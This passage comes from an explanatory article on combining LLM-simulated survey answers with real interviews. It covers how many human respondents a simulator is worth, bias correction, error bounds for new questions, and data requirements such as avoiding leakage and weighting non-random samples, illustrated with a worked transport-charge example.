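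The savings formula helps explain this. With r = 0.2, using all 200 answers for correction is equivalent to having 208 interviews. If the authority uses 100 of the answers for fine-tuning, only 100 remain for correction, and r would have to rise above 0.72 to make up for the loss. Fine-tuning on 100 answers seems unlikely to raise r that much, especially since fine-tuning on Twin-2K-500 made the simulators in Ahn and colleagues' comparison worse at predicting individual differences.

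Fine-tuning makes more sense when an organisation already has many answers to related questions. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) reports a training method that reduced the real data needed by 53 to 69 percent on five public surveys. But a well-trained simulator can still be wrong about a new question, so the authority would need some human answers that it had not used for training.

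### How many respondents is a simulator worth?

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express a simulator's accuracy as a number of human respondents, which is easy to budget with. A simulator is worth 20 respondents if its average squared error over many questions equals that of a random sample of 20 people. They gave 16 models a description of the population and asked directly for the percentage choosing each answer. The models were worth 6 to 23 respondents on 961 questions from older surveys, and 7 to 49 on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained. The newer polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the simulators did better.

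This leads to a simple way to combine a simulation with a survey, which needs no matched profiles. If the simulator is worth 20 respondents, the authority counts its estimate as 20 extra people:

(200 × 40% + 20 × 58%) ÷ 220 = 41.6%

Across many such questions, the combined estimates are about as accurate as a survey of 220 people. The simulator adds the equivalent of 20 respondents to a survey of any size, so it helps small surveys most. It would double the effective sample size of a survey with 20 interviews but add only 1 percent to one with 2,000. The matched correction instead increases the effective sample size by a fixed percentage, and at r = 0.2 it helps more than this method above about 480 interviews.

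Unlike the matched correction, pooling leaves part of the simulator's bias in the estimate. If the simulator is 30 points too high on the driving charge, pooling raises the estimate by 2.7 points, and the usual margin of error does not account for this bias. Such large misses matter a lot because a tenth of the questions produced half of the best simulator's squared error.

Adding more models barely helped because they mostly made the same errors. On the older surveys, all 16 together were worth 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best single model. Real answers to other questions helped much more. On a weekly US poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents with no real answers in the prompt, 38 when the prompt included the real results for three other questions from the same poll, and 50 when it included half the poll. Recent results from other pollsters made almost no difference.

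The improvement was even larger for subgroups. Without any real results, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth a sample of 27 people from the subgroup. With the real result for the whole population in the prompt, it was worth 163. Most of this gain came from an adjustment that needs only arithmetic. Suppose real support for the driving charge is 40 percent in the region, while the simulator puts it at 58 percent in the region and 46 percent in the suburbs. Simulated support is 12 points lower in the suburbs than in the region, so the estimate for real suburban support is 40 − 12 = 28 percent. If true support there is 20 percent, the adjustment cuts the error from 26 points to 8.

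### Limits on the error for a question nobody has asked

Sometimes the authority can't survey anyone, for example because it needs a first estimate for a parking fee by tomorrow. The ordinary margin of error is useless here because it shrinks as the number of simulated answers grows, even if they are all biased. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, therefore limit the number of simulated answers. They use earlier questions with known human results to find the largest number for which the margin of error still usually includes the human result.

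Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, use the errors on earlier questions more directly. Suppose the authority has real and simulated results for 19 earlier questions, and the real figures ranged from 25 points below the simulated ones to 3 points above. If simulated support for the parking fee is 58 percent, there is at least a 90 percent probability that a comparable human survey would find support between 33 and 61 percent. This holds if the new question is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning there is no reason in advance to expect its error to be larger or smaller than theirs.

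Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, also allow for the fact that past survey results are themselves uncertain. Their method has four steps:

1. For each past question, calculate a range that probably contains the true human result. A survey that found 40 percent might give a range of 36 to 44.
2. Take the largest distance between the simulated result and any value in that range. If the simulator said 58 percent, this is 58 − 36 = 22 points.
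3. Sort these worst-case distances across all past questions. The resulting *quantile curve* shows what distance covers half the questions, 90 percent of them, and so on.
4. For a new question, read the curve slightly higher than the desired level, because some of the ranges in step 1 will have missed the truth. If the ranges have an average confidence of 87 percent, a 90 percent bound uses the curve at 0.87 × 0.90 + 0.13 = 0.913.

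If the curve is at 25 points there and simulated support for the parking fee is 45 percent, real support should be between 20 and 70 percent. That range is too wide to tell whether a majority supports the fee, but the authority would at least know that it needs a survey.

The method works with any simulator, but it makes the strong assumption that the new question and the past ones are independent random draws from the same population of questions. A curve based on earlier local transport surveys might suit a question about a parking fee, but one based on questions about national politics could be far too optimistic, and the method doesn't protect against such a change of subject. Even when the assumption holds, the 90 percent figure applies to questions in general, so the bound could fail much more often for the newest or most divisive ones.

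The guarantee also needs many past questions. Lin, Wang and Iyengar tested four models on 235 questions from the World Values Survey. Even with that many, the guaranteed coverage is about 10 percentage points below the stated level, so a 90 percent bound is guaranteed to cover at least about 80 percent of new questions. GPT-4o had the most consistent results, but all four models made some very large errors. A simple prediction from human answers to similarly worded questions did well on most of the curve, so an authority with a good archive of such answers should try that too.

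### What the dataset needs

A mixed design needs a real and a simulated answer to the same question for each person in the human sample. The profiles in the large simulated set must also come from the same population as the human sample, record the same attributes and use the same format. Wei and Zhu met this requirement by using more than three million census survey records per year and limiting the profiles to attributes that the GSS or the health survey also recorded.

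Synthetic profiles with injected preferences violate this requirement, and the correction doesn't reveal the problem. In the earlier example with a perfect simulator, a generator that overstated worry about air quality raised support from 34 to 58 percent. If the authority now interviews 200 people and simulates them from their real profiles, both the real and simulated answers will show about 34 percent support. The measured error is zero, so the full correction leaves the estimate at 58 percent. Using the best weight calculated from the sample, about 0.6, would still give 48 percent. The interviews alone would give about 34 percent, so the authority would do better to ignore the simulation.

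For the same reason, detailed interviews with the 200 don't help if the authority has only a short list of demographics for everyone else. The authority can avoid this problem by using an existing panel. If the panel has detailed profiles of 2,000 people, the authority can simulate all of them and ask a random 200 about the charge.

The answers used for the correction must stay out of the profiles, the prompts and any fine-tuning. Suppose a model wrote the profiles of the 200 from interviews in which they had discussed the charge. The simulator could repeat their opinions almost perfectly, and the measured error would be close to zero. But the other profiles don't contain opinions on the charge, so simulated support among those people would still be 58 percent. The authority would then report a figure near 58 with a very small margin of error. Researchers with few human answers can use *cross-fitting*,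 which splits people into groups and predicts each group's answers with a model trained only on the other groups.

Finally, the 200 people have to be a random sample. If half the region's residents live in the city but 80 percent of the sample does, the sample overrepresents city residents.

| Support for the charge | City | Suburbs | Whole region | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 60% | 20% | 40% | 52% |
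| Simulated | 70% | 46% | 58% | 65.2% |

The sample alone gives 52 percent, which is 12 points too high. The full correction gives 58 + (52 − 65.2) = 44.8 percent. It removes part of the excess because the simulator also predicts more support in the city, but it still assumes that the simulator's error, measured mostly in the city, is the same everywhere. The weight that minimises random error, 0.2, gives 50.6 percent, so it does little to correct the sample's bias. Since the profiles record where people live, the authority can reweight the sample to match the region, which brings the estimate back to 40 percent.

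Weighting can't correct for a difference between the sample and the population that nobody recorded. People who agree to a survey by the transport authority may trust it more than their neighbours do. If the profiles don't record trust, the simulator will predict the same support for these volunteers as for everyone else, and the correction will add their extra support to the estimate. Bogus respondents cause a similar error. If a tenth of the sample says yes to everything, real support of 40 percent appears as 46 percent, and the correction counts those 6 points as simulator error.

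The authority should interview more members of small subgroups if the decision depends on them. A group that makes up 5 percent of the population would account for only about 10 of the 200 people interviewed, and applying the regional correction to this group would assume that the simulator is equally wrong about everyone.
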